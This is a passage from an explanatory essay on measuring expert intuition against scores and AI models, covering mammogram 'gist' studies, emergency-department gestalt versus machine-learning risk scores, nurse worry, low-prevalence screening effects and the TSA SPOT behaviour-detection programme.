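Radiologists describe a similar experience. The vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe told WBUR (2016) that some had said to him, "Sometimes when the image comes up, I just know it's bad." Wolfe, Karla Evans and their colleagues tested this by showing mammograms too briefly to search. In their early work, radiologists who saw the images for a quarter of a second could tell normal from abnormal better than chance, while untrained people could not.

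*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports four further experiments with 49 radiologists. Half of the 120 cases had cancer, and the researchers chose subtle masses and distortions rather than bright spots that anyone might notice. Each image appeared for half a second, followed by an outline of the breasts. The radiologist clicked where an abnormality seemed most likely, then rated the case from 0 (clearly abnormal) to 100 (clearly normal).

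The researchers measured accuracy by d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average impressions that abnormal and normal images make. A d′ of 0 means that the viewer cannot tell abnormal images from normal ones. For ordinary pairs of mammograms, d′ was about 1. Under the usual assumptions, this corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, or 69% correct if the viewer makes both kinds of error equally often. But the radiologists' clicks landed on the abnormality only 21% of the time, compared with 18% for random clicks.

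If the radiologists were not seeing the lesion, they may have been responding to a difference between the two breasts. To test this, the researchers paired a cancerous breast with a normal one from another woman. Performance fell to a d′ of 0.66 but stayed well above chance. Radiologists who saw only one breast also did better than chance, even when it was the healthy breast of a woman who had cancer in the other one.

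The researchers then cut the images into patches, each about an eighth of a breast. Patches without the lesion still gave a d′ of 0.33 to 0.40, whichever breast they came from. This is weak, but d′ grows with the square root of the number of independent samples, so Evans and colleagues calculate that eight such patches would give 0.9 to 1.2, about what radiologists achieved with a whole breast. Removing fine detail from the images greatly reduced performance, while removing coarse structure made no significant difference. The cue therefore seems to be in the fine texture of the tissue, spread across both breasts.

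Breast density is an alternative explanation, because dense tissue is itself a risk factor for cancer. Other radiologists rated the density of each image, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the judgments of abnormality (0.02 in the first experiment). However, performance on the healthy breast was no better than density alone could have produced, and Evans and colleagues accept that a larger experiment might find a connection.

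Later studies used mammograms taken before any cancer was visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, included images from women who later developed the disease but whose mammograms had been reported as normal at the time. Of their 23 radiologists, 20 showed some ability to pick out these images. Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the “gist” of breast cancer in mammograms*, went back three years. The AUCs were 0.53 and 0.54, barely better than guessing, as listed in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists 'get the gist' of cancer in breast images*. More viewing time does not seem to help. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, let radiologists look for as long as they liked and found no consistent improvement over a half-second look.

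AI models have since extracted more information from such images. A 2025 review, *Deep learning in breast cancer risk prediction*, lists AUCs of 0.66 to 0.75 for predicting cancer within three years. The data behind the highest figure included cancers found at screening, so part of that score may come from detecting disease that was already there. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Personalization in Breast Cancer Screening*, gives 0.76 to 0.81, on a measure closely related to AUC, for a model called Mirai. These studies used different women from the glimpse experiments, so the figures do not show how much the models beat radiologists by. They do show that a model can detect a cue that experts struggle to describe. But a model can also miss such a cue. In *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021), adding radiologists'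 half-second ratings to a leading deep-learning tool improved the tool's detection of cancer.

### Finding a cue without asking

Evans and colleagues swapped breasts, filtered images and cut out patches to narrow down a cue without asking a radiologist to describe it. The same approach works on AI models, so we can compare the cues they rely on with those experts rely on. Faces are a good example because looking ill is close to what the ward nurse could not explain.

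John Axelsson and colleagues, whose results Bownds (2018) reproduces, photographed 16 healthy volunteers twice, once after a placebo and once after an injection of a bacterial substance that makes people briefly ill. Untrained observers could tell the sick photographs from the healthy ones, but not well (AUC of 0.62). They rated the sick faces as having paler lips and skin, redder eyes, droopier eyelids and mouths, and more swelling. People can name some of these signs. In *Human sickness detection is not dependent on cultural experience*, Swedish, Mexican and Seri observers all reported using droopy eyelids, although the study had only 13 faces.

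These ratings show how sick faces differ from healthy ones, but not which differences the observers used. For example, the mouth might droop visibly while every observer judges by the eyes. Reviews do not resolve this either. *Quantification of facial cues for acute illness* lists 35 cues from 13 studies, and most of them come from only one study.

In **masking** experiments, researchers cover one part of an image and see whether judgments get worse, or show only that part and see whether judgments stay good. An evaluator can give an AI model the same masked images. In *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness*, Castela Forte, Voinea and colleagues (2021) did something similar by training a separate network on each of four parts of the face and a combined network on all four. They had few photographs of sick people, so they used make-up to give 26 volunteers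 seven signs of illness, and software to copy the effect onto 164 other faces. They tested the networks on 38 photographs of 19 people from the injection experiments.

| Judge | AUC | Ill faces flagged | Healthy faces left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network: mouth | 0.68 | 84% | 58% |
| Network: eyes | 0.57 | 63% | 58% |
| Network: nose | 0.55 | 89% | 42% |
| Network: skin | 0.51 | 11% | 95% |
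| Network: all four | 0.67 | 100% | 42% |
| Untrained people, whole face | 0.62 | 52% | 70% |

The networks did as well with the mouth alone as with the whole face. The combined network had a fairly similar AUC to the human observers but behaved very differently, classifying every ill person as ill along with 11 of the 19 healthy people. Pallor may still be useful despite the skin result, because the make-up was more pronounced than real illness and the lighting differed between the two sets of photographs, which could easily distort a judgment about colour. A more basic limitation for studying tacit knowledge is that the researchers painted on signs already in the literature, so their networks could not learn a sign that nobody had listed.

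**Random noise.** This technique needs no list. The researcher takes one neutral face, covers it with faint random speckle that changes on every trial, and asks each time whether the person looks ill. At each point x of the image, the researcher then calculates

C(x) = average speckle when the answer was "ill" − average speckle when it was "well".

C(x) is close to zero where the speckle has no effect on the answer. If higher numbers stand for brighter speckle, a clearly negative C(x) at the corners of the mouth means that darkness there pushes the answer towards "ill". The map can therefore reveal a cue that neither the researcher nor the observer had thought of.

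The method needs many trials. If the speckle has a standard deviation of 1, C(x) still varies by chance by about 0.14 after 100 answers of each kind, and by about 0.045 after 1,000 of each. An AI model can answer thousands of times in minutes, but few radiologists would agree to do so. The method also works only for cues that stay in one place. A texture spread across the whole breast would mostly cancel out in the average.

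Eye tracking shows where an expert looks. HealthDay (2025) describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without advice from an AI system. With the advice they found more cancers and, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), devoted more of their attention to suspicious areas. But people can look at something without using it, and a radiologist who sees an image for half a second has time for perhaps two fixations, which would reveal little about a cue spread across the whole image. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a map of the regions where small changes alter its output most. If that map matches experts' gaze, an evaluator should check how the model was trained before concluding much from the match. GazeX, a 2026 model described in *Seeing through experts' eyes*, was trained on radiologists' gaze, so it would match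 their gaze even if it had not found the same cues independently.

**Changing one feature.** The most direct method is to edit a photograph so that only the corners of the mouth droop, and see whether the judgment changes. This tests whether the feature causes the judgment, which the other ratings and gaze maps do not. It is the picture version of the paired cases about the baby on the scales. The method requires a feature to test, so it makes sense to use masking or noise first to find one. Running the same edits on people and on a model lets evaluators compare the effects. If lowering the mouth corners changes the people's answers but not the model's, the model is not using that cue. If the model's answers change when only the background changes, it is using a signal that nobody intended.

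### Whether the cue is unconscious

None of this shows that an expert is unaware of a cue. *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) sets two requirements for showing that. The question put to the expert must be about the information that actually guides performance (the "information criterion"), and it must detect conscious knowledge at least as well as the task does (the "sensitivity criterion"). Newell and Shanks later included both among their four criteria, as relevance and sensitivity.

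In an experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues, people pressed a button to show which quarter of a screen a target had appeared in. Trials came in groups of seven, and the positions on trials 1, 3, 4 and 6 together determined the position on trial 7. People got faster at trial 7 over thousands of repetitions, but none could state any of the rules. Shanks and St. John reply that people could get faster without knowing a complete rule. For instance, when the target appeared in one particular quarter on trial 6, two of the quarters were twice as likely as the other two on trial 7. Someone who had noticed only that would speed up, but the experimenters would still have counted them as unaware. The experimenters also questioned people away from the screen and buttons, though seeing them might have prompted people's memory.

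In another experiment that they discuss, asking earlier created a different problem by drawing participants' attention to what they were supposed to be unaware of. Participants showed awareness of 18% of the relationships between stimuli when questioned only at the end, but 77% when they also had to answer questions during learning.

The radiology result is not good evidence of unconscious knowledge, because it fails the information criterion. The radiologists could tell that something was wrong but could not point to it. The click tested whether they knew where the lesion was, but the evidence from the healthy breast suggests that they were using a texture with no particular location. A radiologist who was fully aware that the tissue looked wrong all over would still have clicked more or less at random.

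The result is better on sensitivity, but still inadequate. Radiologists clicked and gave their ratings in matching circumstances, just after the image disappeared. However, in the condition with ordinary pairs, 14 radiologists saw 20 cancers each, giving only 280 clicks. If they were guessing, about 18% of clicks would land on the abnormality, and that share would typically vary by about 2.3 percentage points either way. The observed 21% is compatible with guessing, and also with a real ability to locate a few of the lesions.

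*Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* comes closer by having trained novices say whether they were guessing or knew. Those who had learned the normal images fastest judged abnormality better on the trials where they said they knew. This suggests some awareness of having grounds for a judgment, though not of what the grounds are. For a proper test, researchers would first have to identify which aspect of the texture matters, and so far they have only narrowed it down to fine detail. They would then show radiologists two patches for half a second and ask which is more abnormal in that respect. If radiologists failed at that but could still say which patch came from a woman with cancer, the case for an unconscious cue would be strong.

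So far, the glimpse experiments show that a cue carries information, but radiologists have not been properly asked to describe it. An AI model's written account of its own answer needs the same two checks, since a model that does not mention texture may not have been asked about it.

### At working prevalence and pace

Laboratory conditions can make a skill look worse than it is, as photographs did for the chick sexers. They can also make it look more useful than it is. Half of the women in the glimpse experiments had cancer, whereas Evans and colleagues put the figure in screening at about 0.3%. North American screening programmes call back about 10% of women and miss 20% to 30% of cancers.

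Suppose a radiologist screened 10,000 women, 30 of them with cancer, using only half-second glimpses, and her d′ was 1. If she called back 10% of the healthy women, or 997, she would find about 12 of the 30 cancers. Roughly one in 85 of the women called back would have the disease. This assumes that her d′ stays the same when cancer is rare, which is doubtful because people search differently for things they seldom find.

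Wolfe says that nobody would ever want to screen this way. In practice, a first impression is useful only if it adds something to an ordinary reading, in which the radiologist has time to search and can compare earlier images. To test this, researchers could have radiologists in a normal screening programme record a first impression of each woman's images before reading them as usual, and then follow the women for several years. The ordinary reading would miss only six to nine of the 30 cancers in 10,000 women, so the study would need many tens of thousands of women to show whether first impressions had picked out the missed cancers.

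## Expert intuition compared with scores and models

Psychologists have been asking since the 1950s whether an expert's impression of a case adds anything to the recorded data. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians with simple formulas. The formulas usually did at least as well. Dawes (1979), in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, describes one such task, using test scores, grades and letters of recommendation to predict how university staff would rate new PhDs. A linear model, which multiplies each piece of information by a weight and adds up the results, did better than people who were supposed to be skilled at this. The pattern held as evidence accumulated. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's 1996 preface, in which he reported that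 no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician.

*Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) describes Meehl's question as whether clinicians or statistics are better at combining data. This is different from who is better at noticing things. Someone has to read and rate a letter of recommendation before a formula can weight the rating, so a formula may combine evidence better than experts and still depend on them to collect it. In several of Meehl's studies, however, clinicians did no better than the formulas even though they had extra information.

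### Why a model of an expert can beat the expert

In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients by their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. He modelled each psychologist by finding the weights on those scores that best reproduced that psychologist's judgments. Although the patients' actual diagnoses were not used to fit the model, it usually predicted them better than the psychologist it was based on.

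This is because people are inconsistent. Suppose a psychologist rates a profile 7 out of 10 for psychosis on Monday and rates an identical one 5 on Thursday, because she is tired or has just seen a more disturbed patient. The profiles are the same, so the difference between her ratings cannot help predict the diagnosis. A model fitted to all her ratings applies her usual weights without the day-to-day variation, so it gives both profiles the same score, perhaps 6.

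An AI system trained on an expert's labels can benefit in the same way. It may become more accurate than the expert without learning anything the expert noticed outside the data. But the model also loses any of the expert's knowledge that a weighted sum of the listed scores cannot express. It predicts better than the expert only if the benefit outweighs this loss.

### What equal accuracy can hide

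Psychologists measure these two losses with the lens model, which grew out of Egon Brunswik's work on perception. The evaluator lists the cues in the data and fits two linear models to them, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the expert's judgment. The expert's accuracy then splits into two parts:

accuracy = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

Every quantity here is a correlation, for which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

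- **Accuracy** is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- **Re** is the correlation between the outcomes and the first model's predictions. It shows how predictable the outcome is from the listed cues.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the second model's predictions. It shows how closely a weighted sum of the listed cues reproduces the expert.
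- **G** is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high if the expert weights the cues much as the outcomes warrant.
- **C** is the correlation between the errors of the two models, meaning the parts of the outcome and of the judgment that the listed cues leave unexplained.

The first part of the sum is the accuracy the expert achieves through the listed cues, and the second is the rest. Suppose a nurse rates some patients as sicker than a model of her judgments would predict from their charts. If those patients also turn out to be sicker than their charts indicate, C is positive. C therefore captures valid knowledge outside the listed cues, such as how a patient looked.

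A hypothetical expert has G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0.3. The first part of the expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, and the second is 0.3 × 0.714 × 0.6 = 0.129, for a total of about 0.63. The model of the expert applies the cues consistently and uses no information beyond them, so its accuracy is G·Re = 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, about the same as the expert's.

An evaluator who compared only these two results might miss that a fifth of the expert's accuracy comes from knowledge outside the listed cues. Without that knowledge, the expert would score only 0.50. The comparison hides its contribution because the expert's inconsistency happens to lower accuracy about as much as the outside knowledge raises it.

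Setting the two accuracies equal gives the exact condition. The expert beats the model of the expert only when

C > (G·Re / √(1−Re²)) · √((1−Rs) / (1+Rs)).

In the example, the threshold is 0.29. It would rise to 0.44 if Rs were 0.6 instead of 0.8. An expert whose judgments fit the listed cues loosely therefore needs a lot of outside knowledge just to match the model.

A model trained on the outcomes would be more accurate than both the expert and a model trained on the expert's judgments, with an accuracy of Re, or 0.70. Adding the expert's judgment to that model would raise its accuracy to √(0.7² + 0.3² × (1−0.7²)), or 0.73. So an AI system can be more accurate than an expert and still lack some of the expert's knowledge.

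A positive C does not prove that the expert used an unlisted cue. In Goldberg's data the two sets of errors were correlated, although the psychologists judged from the questionnaire scores alone. Some of them had probably responded to patterns that a weighted sum misses, for instance by treating one high score as serious only when another was low. A more flexible model can pick up such patterns. C can also be positive because the judgment changed the outcome, as when a worried nurse has a patient moved to intensive care. Measuring C also takes many cases. With 100, an estimate of 0.3 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.5.

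### First impressions in the emergency department

Hospital researchers have compared clinicians with scores and models in real time, usually using AUC rather than correlation. Many study clinical gestalt, a clinician's overall impression of a patient formed without a scoring rule.

*Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients* (Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 444 patients in Basel who had signs of infection and abnormal vital signs. After a brief first contact, and before any blood results or scans, the doctor in charge rated the probability of a bacterial infection from 0 to 10. The median rating was 8.2 for patients with a bacterial infection and 2.3 for those with a viral one. The ratings had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for C-reactive protein, the best of the blood tests, and 0.65 for the National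 Early Warning Score (NEWS), which gives points for abnormal vital signs.

These are weak benchmarks because NEWS measures how ill a patient is, not what kind of organism is responsible, and the researchers did not combine the blood tests into a single model. The reference diagnoses may also have favoured the doctors. Tests for microbes established the diagnosis in 201 patients, and experts decided the other 243 by reading charts. The experts did not see the doctors' marks, but the charts included reports and letters that could reflect the same doctors' suspicions. The results were similar when the researchers kept only the diagnoses they considered highly certain, although many of those also came from the experts.

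The doctors did less well at predicting death. They answered yes or no to whether each patient had more than a 50% chance of dying within 30 days. They said yes for 82 patients, 16 of whom died, and no for 12 others who died. The published AUC is 0.84 for the doctors' answers and 0.83 for NEWS, but both figures are adjusted for age and sex. The AUC of a yes-or-no answer alone is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which were 57.1% and 83.4% here, giving 0.70. The difference between 0.70 and 0.84 must come from the patients' age and sex.

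*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack et al., 2024) compared doctors' intuition with four standard screening scores and a statistical model. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In an American emergency department, 59 senior doctors rated its likelihood from 0 to 100 in critically ill patients, 15 minutes after they arrived. The study covered 2,484 encounters and excluded patients with injuries or an obvious diagnosis. The doctors' ratings had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.66 or 0.67 for the screening scores and 0.84 for the model when it was limited to data available at 15 minutes. Using data from the first hour changed the results little.

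This is good evidence that the doctors knew something that was missing from the model, but how much better they did is uncertain. The outcome was a diagnosis of sepsis at discharge, which 275 patients received. A doctor who suspects sepsis early will order tests for it and record the suspicion, which makes the diagnosis more likely to appear in the discharge record. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the study counted the patient as not having it.

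van Dam, Lasso Peña and colleagues (2024), in *Acute internal medicine physicians’ clinical intuition based on acute care telephone referral*, tested what remains of intuition when the doctor cannot see the patient. In Maastricht, ten experienced doctors took calls from colleagues who were referring 333 patients to the emergency department. During the call or straight after it, they estimated each patient's chances of admission and of death within 31 days. They could not change these answers later. The AUC was 0.72 for admission and 0.73 for death.

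The doctors felt a sense of alarm about 55% of the patients. Alarm was associated with 1.9 times the odds of admission, but being 65 or older was associated with 2.0 times the odds, and knowing a patient's age takes no intuition. The researchers did not test a score or model on the same calls, so the study cannot show whether the doctors used anything beyond such obvious facts.

### When the models did better

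van Doorn, Stassen and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of machine learning models versus clinical evaluation for mortality prediction*, found the opposite result for deaths among patients with sepsis. They trained a machine-learning model on 1,244 patients from the same Maastricht hospital, using laboratory results and clinical data from the first two hours. They then compared it with four doctors on 100 further patients. The model had an AUC of 0.85, the doctors 0.74, and three clinical scores between 0.63 and 0.75.

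Only 13 of the 100 patients died, so the model's sensitivity of 92% means that it flagged 12 of 13 deaths. The published confidence interval, from 87% to 95%, is far too narrow for so few deaths. A standard calculation gives 64% to nearly 100%. More importantly, the doctors read simulated health records and never met the patients, which the researchers acknowledge may have underestimated the doctors' performance. In lens-model terms, the design removed any knowledge that came from seeing the patient. The study therefore compared how well the doctors and the model combined recorded data, which was Meehl's question, and its result agreed with his.

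A later trial at the hospital, MARS-ED, removed that handicap because the doctors had examined the patients. It tested RISKINDEX, a machine-learning score based on a patient's age, sex and routine laboratory tests. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports the results for 1,303 patients, of whom 90 died within 31 days. The doctors' answers to three questions about concern, severity and surprise still had lower AUCs (0.73 to 0.76) than RISKINDEX (0.84).

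The doctors in the trial predicted death barely better than doctors who had only taken a telephone call. The two groups assessed different patients and answered different questions, and the telephone study had so few deaths that its AUC could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.81. Still, the comparison gives no sign that a full examination helped much.

Better prediction also had almost no effect on treatment. Doctors in one half of the trial saw the RISKINDEX result after making a preliminary plan, and they changed the plan for one of 644 patients. The score was about what they had expected in 47% of cases. Even when the score was higher than expected, a doctor cannot work out what to do differently just from knowing that a patient is likely to die within a month.

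*Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions* (Nover, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. In it, 574 triage nurses in New York made yes-or-no predictions of hospital admission for 46,912 emergency visits. The nurses correctly identified 64.8% of the patients who were later admitted and 85.7% of those who were not. A machine-learning model identified 70.8% of the admitted patients, and 61% of its positive predictions were correct, compared with 52% of the nurses'.

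The nurses' sensitivity and specificity imply that only about one patient in five was admitted, so predicting "no" every time would have been about 80% accurate. The nurses' accuracy was only slightly higher, at 81.6%. Part of the model's success came from the nurses, because its inputs included their triage notes and the urgency level they had assigned, which was one of its strongest single predictors.

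Nover and colleagues also combined the two predictions, giving the model and the nurse one vote each. Predicting admission required more than half the votes, so both had to favour it. Accuracy fell slightly, from 86.7% for the model alone to 86.2%, and they concluded that the nurses added nothing. But under this rule, a nurse who knew something extra about a patient the model had missed could not have corrected the error.

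The table compares the main results as AUCs. The triage nurses' AUC is the average of their sensitivity and specificity.

| Study | What the expert had to go on | Outcome | Expert | Simple scores | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espejo and colleagues | Brief contact, no test results | Bacterial infection | 0.87 | 0.63–0.65 | None |
| Knack and colleagues | First 15 minutes | Sepsis diagnosis | 0.90 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.84 |
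| van Dam and colleagues | Telephone call | Death in 31 days | 0.73 | None | None |
| van Doorn and colleagues | Records only | Death in 31 days | 0.74 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.85 |
| MARS-ED, from ReachMD | Full assessment | Death in 31 days | 0.73–0.76 | 0.65–0.75 | 0.84 |
| Nover and colleagues | Triage | Admission | 0.75 | None | 0.89 |

The doctors did best at diagnosis, and the models did best at predicting who would die. One possible reason is that people need feedback to develop reliable intuition. An emergency doctor can often find out within days whether an infection was bacterial, but may never hear that a patient died three weeks later. Doctors may also have had an advantage at diagnosis because diagnoses, unlike deaths, partly reflect doctors' opinions. These studies cannot separate the two explanations, because none tested the same doctors against a strong model on both a diagnosis and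 a death.

### How far nurses' worry has been put into words

Nurses see patients for longer than emergency doctors and may notice changes that a first impression would miss. In the Mayo Clinic study by Romero-Brufau and colleagues, nurses' worry grades predicted transfer to intensive care with an AUC of at least 0.92, which is better than most published warning scores. But the researchers did not run a score on the same patients, and there were only 76 transfers. Because transfers were so rare, even patients with the top worry grade had only a 5.8% daily risk of transfer. When worry rose during a shift, nurses contacted a doctor or another senior clinician in at least 93% of cases, which adds to the doubt about whether worry predicted the transfers or helped to cause them.

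It is unclear whether two nurses would worry about the same patients. For 611 patient-shifts, a charge nurse separately assessed the patient, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But nurses judged only about 2% of patients to be deteriorating at the start of shifts, and two nurses who each picked 2% at random would agree about 96% of the time.

If worry rests on cues that nurses can describe, a hospital could record those cues and give them to a model. In lens-model terms, this would move knowledge out of C and into the listed cues. The review by Douw and colleagues suggests that a good part of worry could be recorded this way. Nurses described patients who pressed the buzzer more often, could not get comfortable in bed or in a chair, or needed more oxygen to keep the same reading. Many of the signs compared the patient with their earlier state,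 such as being "just a bit paler" or breathing slightly faster than the day before. A model that receives only the latest readings would miss these changes even if the chart contained every reading.

Other grounds for worry have been hard to describe. Of the 13 studies in the review that drew on nurses' accounts, 11 included worry because a patient somehow looked or behaved wrong, and 11 included worry from simply knowing that something was wrong. No other group of signs appeared in as many studies.

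The Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score turns worry into a checklist of nine items. *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, a commentary on a similar scale, lists these items, which match nine of the ten groups in the review. The missing group is knowing without a rationale. One item is still the nurse's own "subjective observations", so ticking it records that the nurse saw something but not what. According to Romero-Brufau and colleagues, a prospective study found that the checklist improved on calling criteria based on vital signs alone, though the study did not include medical wards.

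Researchers can also infer nurses' worry without asking them to describe it, an approach that comes from a system called CONCERN. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) found that, in intensive care records, how often nurses recorded observations predicted death or cardiac arrest as well as a vital-signs score did (AUC 0.67 for each). Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.71.

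### How to make the comparison fair

To find out whether experts have something an AI system lacks, an evaluator should record the experts' impressions before test results arrive. Once a doctor has seen a blood result, their impression may simply repeat it, and the model has the same result. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) specifies that doctors answer the trial's questions only after fully assessing the patient, so their answers measure considered judgment rather than a first impression. The model should also receive only data available up to the minute the expert answers. Otherwise it may outperform the expert only because it received laboratory results that the expert did not have.

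Experts should rate each patient's risk from 0 to 100 instead of answering yes or no. A yes-or-no answer mixes up how well an expert ranks patients by risk with the expert's threshold for saying yes. The Basel doctors said that 82 patients would probably die, when only 16 did. They may have ranked the patients well and set the threshold too low, but nobody can tell from their answers. With ratings, an evaluator can check the ranking by AUC and separately check whether about 30% of the patients rated 30 have the outcome.

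Experts should be asked to estimate the same outcome their ratings are scored against. RISKINDEX was built to predict death within 31 days, but the MARS-ED doctors were asked how concerned they were and how severely ill the patient was. A patient with a dangerous but treatable condition might rate highly on both and still be very likely to live. The third question, whether the doctor would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days, was closer to the outcome but allowed only a yes or no answer. The doctors might have done better if they had been asked for the probability of death, as in the telephone study.

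Experts' apparent advantage can depend heavily on what they are compared with. In the study by Knack and colleagues, doctors led the usual screening scores by 0.23 but the statistical model by only 0.06, so roughly three-quarters of their apparent advantage was available from data already in the record. The choice of comparison also matters on the wards. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six warning scores across 362,926 patient encounters. The best, a machine-learning model called eCARTv5, had an AUC of 0.895, against 0.831 for NEWS. The Mayo nurses' 0.92 is far less impressive compared with eCARTv5's result than with NEWS's, although the patients and outcomes differed.

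Even these models are modest by current standards. RISKINDEX uses only laboratory values, age and sex, and the New York model used a small language model to read triage notes. Researchers have begun to test newer systems in hospitals. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) covers one of these, SHAKED, which combines several large language models, but describes prospective evidence on AI decision support in emergency departments as still limited.

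A current system could take the same test as the doctors in the sepsis study. At 15 minutes it would receive the triage note, the vital signs and the patient's history, and both it and the doctor would give a probability of sepsis from 0 to 100. As with the nurse's note in the neonatal test cases, the evaluator could then add a video of the patient's first minutes in the room to see whether any advantage the doctor had came from something visible, though the video would leave out touch and smell.

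## Records from security screening and fraud investigation

In most of the hospital comparisons, researchers could find out what happened to every patient, but nobody can do this for every airport passenger or insurance claim. Security screeners and fraud investigators look for rare targets who change their methods to avoid being caught. When screeners or investigators miss one, usually no one finds out, so they get little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition. An evaluator who builds an answer key from their records has a related problem, because the records contain outcomes only for the cases that someone chose to check.

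### When almost every alarm is false

Suppose that one airport passenger in 10,000 carries a threat, and that a screening system flags 90% of the threats and 5% of everyone else. Among a million passengers there are 100 threats, and the system flags 90 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 harmless passengers, so about one alarm in 556 is real.

Catching more threats barely raises the share of alarms that are real. Even if the system caught all 100 threats, only one alarm in 501 would be real. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would help far more, raising the share to one in 57.

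A typical test would hide this problem. Threats are hard to collect, so designers often make them a larger share of the test set than they are of real passengers. In a set of 500 threats and 500 harmless passengers, the same system would raise 450 true alarms and 25 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be real. Its AUC would be 0.925 both in the test and at the airport, because AUC does not depend on how common threats are. The test also has too few harmless passengers to measure low false-alarm rates reliably, which matters most. A system with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would flag two or three of the 500, and a system ten times better would usually flag none, a difference too small to rely on.

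### People miss what they seldom see

Padding a test set also changes how people perform. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people became four times as likely to miss a target when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that in many tasks the miss rate rises from 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers change only how common the targets are. Professional screeners and radiologists show the effect too. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of trials from the smartphone game Airport Scanner and found that players were very poor at detecting the rarest items.

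Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. According to Caruso and colleagues, most studies find that people can tell rare targets from other objects as well as they can common ones, but want more evidence before they call something a target. People may also give up the search sooner. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention.

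Feedback, which normally helps people develop good intuition, can make this problem worse. A screener who learns the result of every search is told almost every time that nothing was there, and becomes more reluctant to raise an alarm. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on identifying abnormal blood cells in which experts and novices became more reluctant to report rare targets only when they received feedback.

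An AI system may therefore look worse than it is when it is tested against people on a set padded with threats. A screener might find 90% of threats when half the bags contain one, but only 65% at work. An image classifier with a fixed threshold that finds 80% in both settings would find fewer threats than the screener in the test but more at the airport. However, the screener would also raise fewer false alarms at work. If she raised them on 10% of harmless bags in the test, and only her threshold changed, she would raise them on about 1.5% at work. The evaluator needs her miss rate and false alarm rate under working conditions to decide which is better.

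A language model may not keep the same threshold if it reads many cases in one session, since earlier cases could influence how it judges later ones. An evaluator can check this by having the model judge the same cases first among many threats and then among few.

### Watching passengers for signs of intent

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran a programme called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) because it believed that trained officers could pick out dangerous passengers by watching them. The main evaluation is *Aviation Security* (2013), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. By 2012 about 3,000 SPOT officers were working at 176 airports, and TSA had spent about $900 million on the programme since 2007.

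Officers worked in pairs and needed less than 30 seconds to assess an average passenger. They gave points for behaviour that was unusual for that checkpoint. The Intercept (2015) published the confidential checklist. Fidgeting, whistling and sweaty palms were worth one point each, a rigid posture two, and appearing to be in disguise three. Officers deducted two points for what looked like a married couple if both were over 55. Passengers who reached a set total were searched while officers chatted with them and kept watching. If their points passed a second threshold, officers called the police.

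TSA had turned suspicion into a list of cues, but it deployed the list nationally without first checking whether the cues predicted anything. GAO looked for evidence in four reviews that together covered more than 400 studies of lie detection. People who judged by behaviour were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One review found that people trained in fields such as law enforcement did no better than people without such training. Another found that in experiments people move their hands, feet and legs less when they lie, contrary to the common belief that liars move more.

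The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, had commissioned its own study, and the results looked impressive. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on whether that meant someone with forged documents, someone with a prohibited item or someone the police arrested. GAO found that the two groups had not received the same treatment:

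- Officers knew which passengers they had picked at random, so they may have searched them less carefully.
- Passengers picked for their behaviour began the search with enough points for a referral, while those picked at random began with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, and nobody could be arrested without that call.
- Some of the random selection was not random. At one airport officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and stopped the seventh passenger.

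The arrests suggest these differences mattered. Every randomly selected passenger whom police arrested had forged documents or a prohibited item. Most of those arrested after a behavioural referral had neither, and police held them for reasons such as outstanding warrants or public drunkenness.

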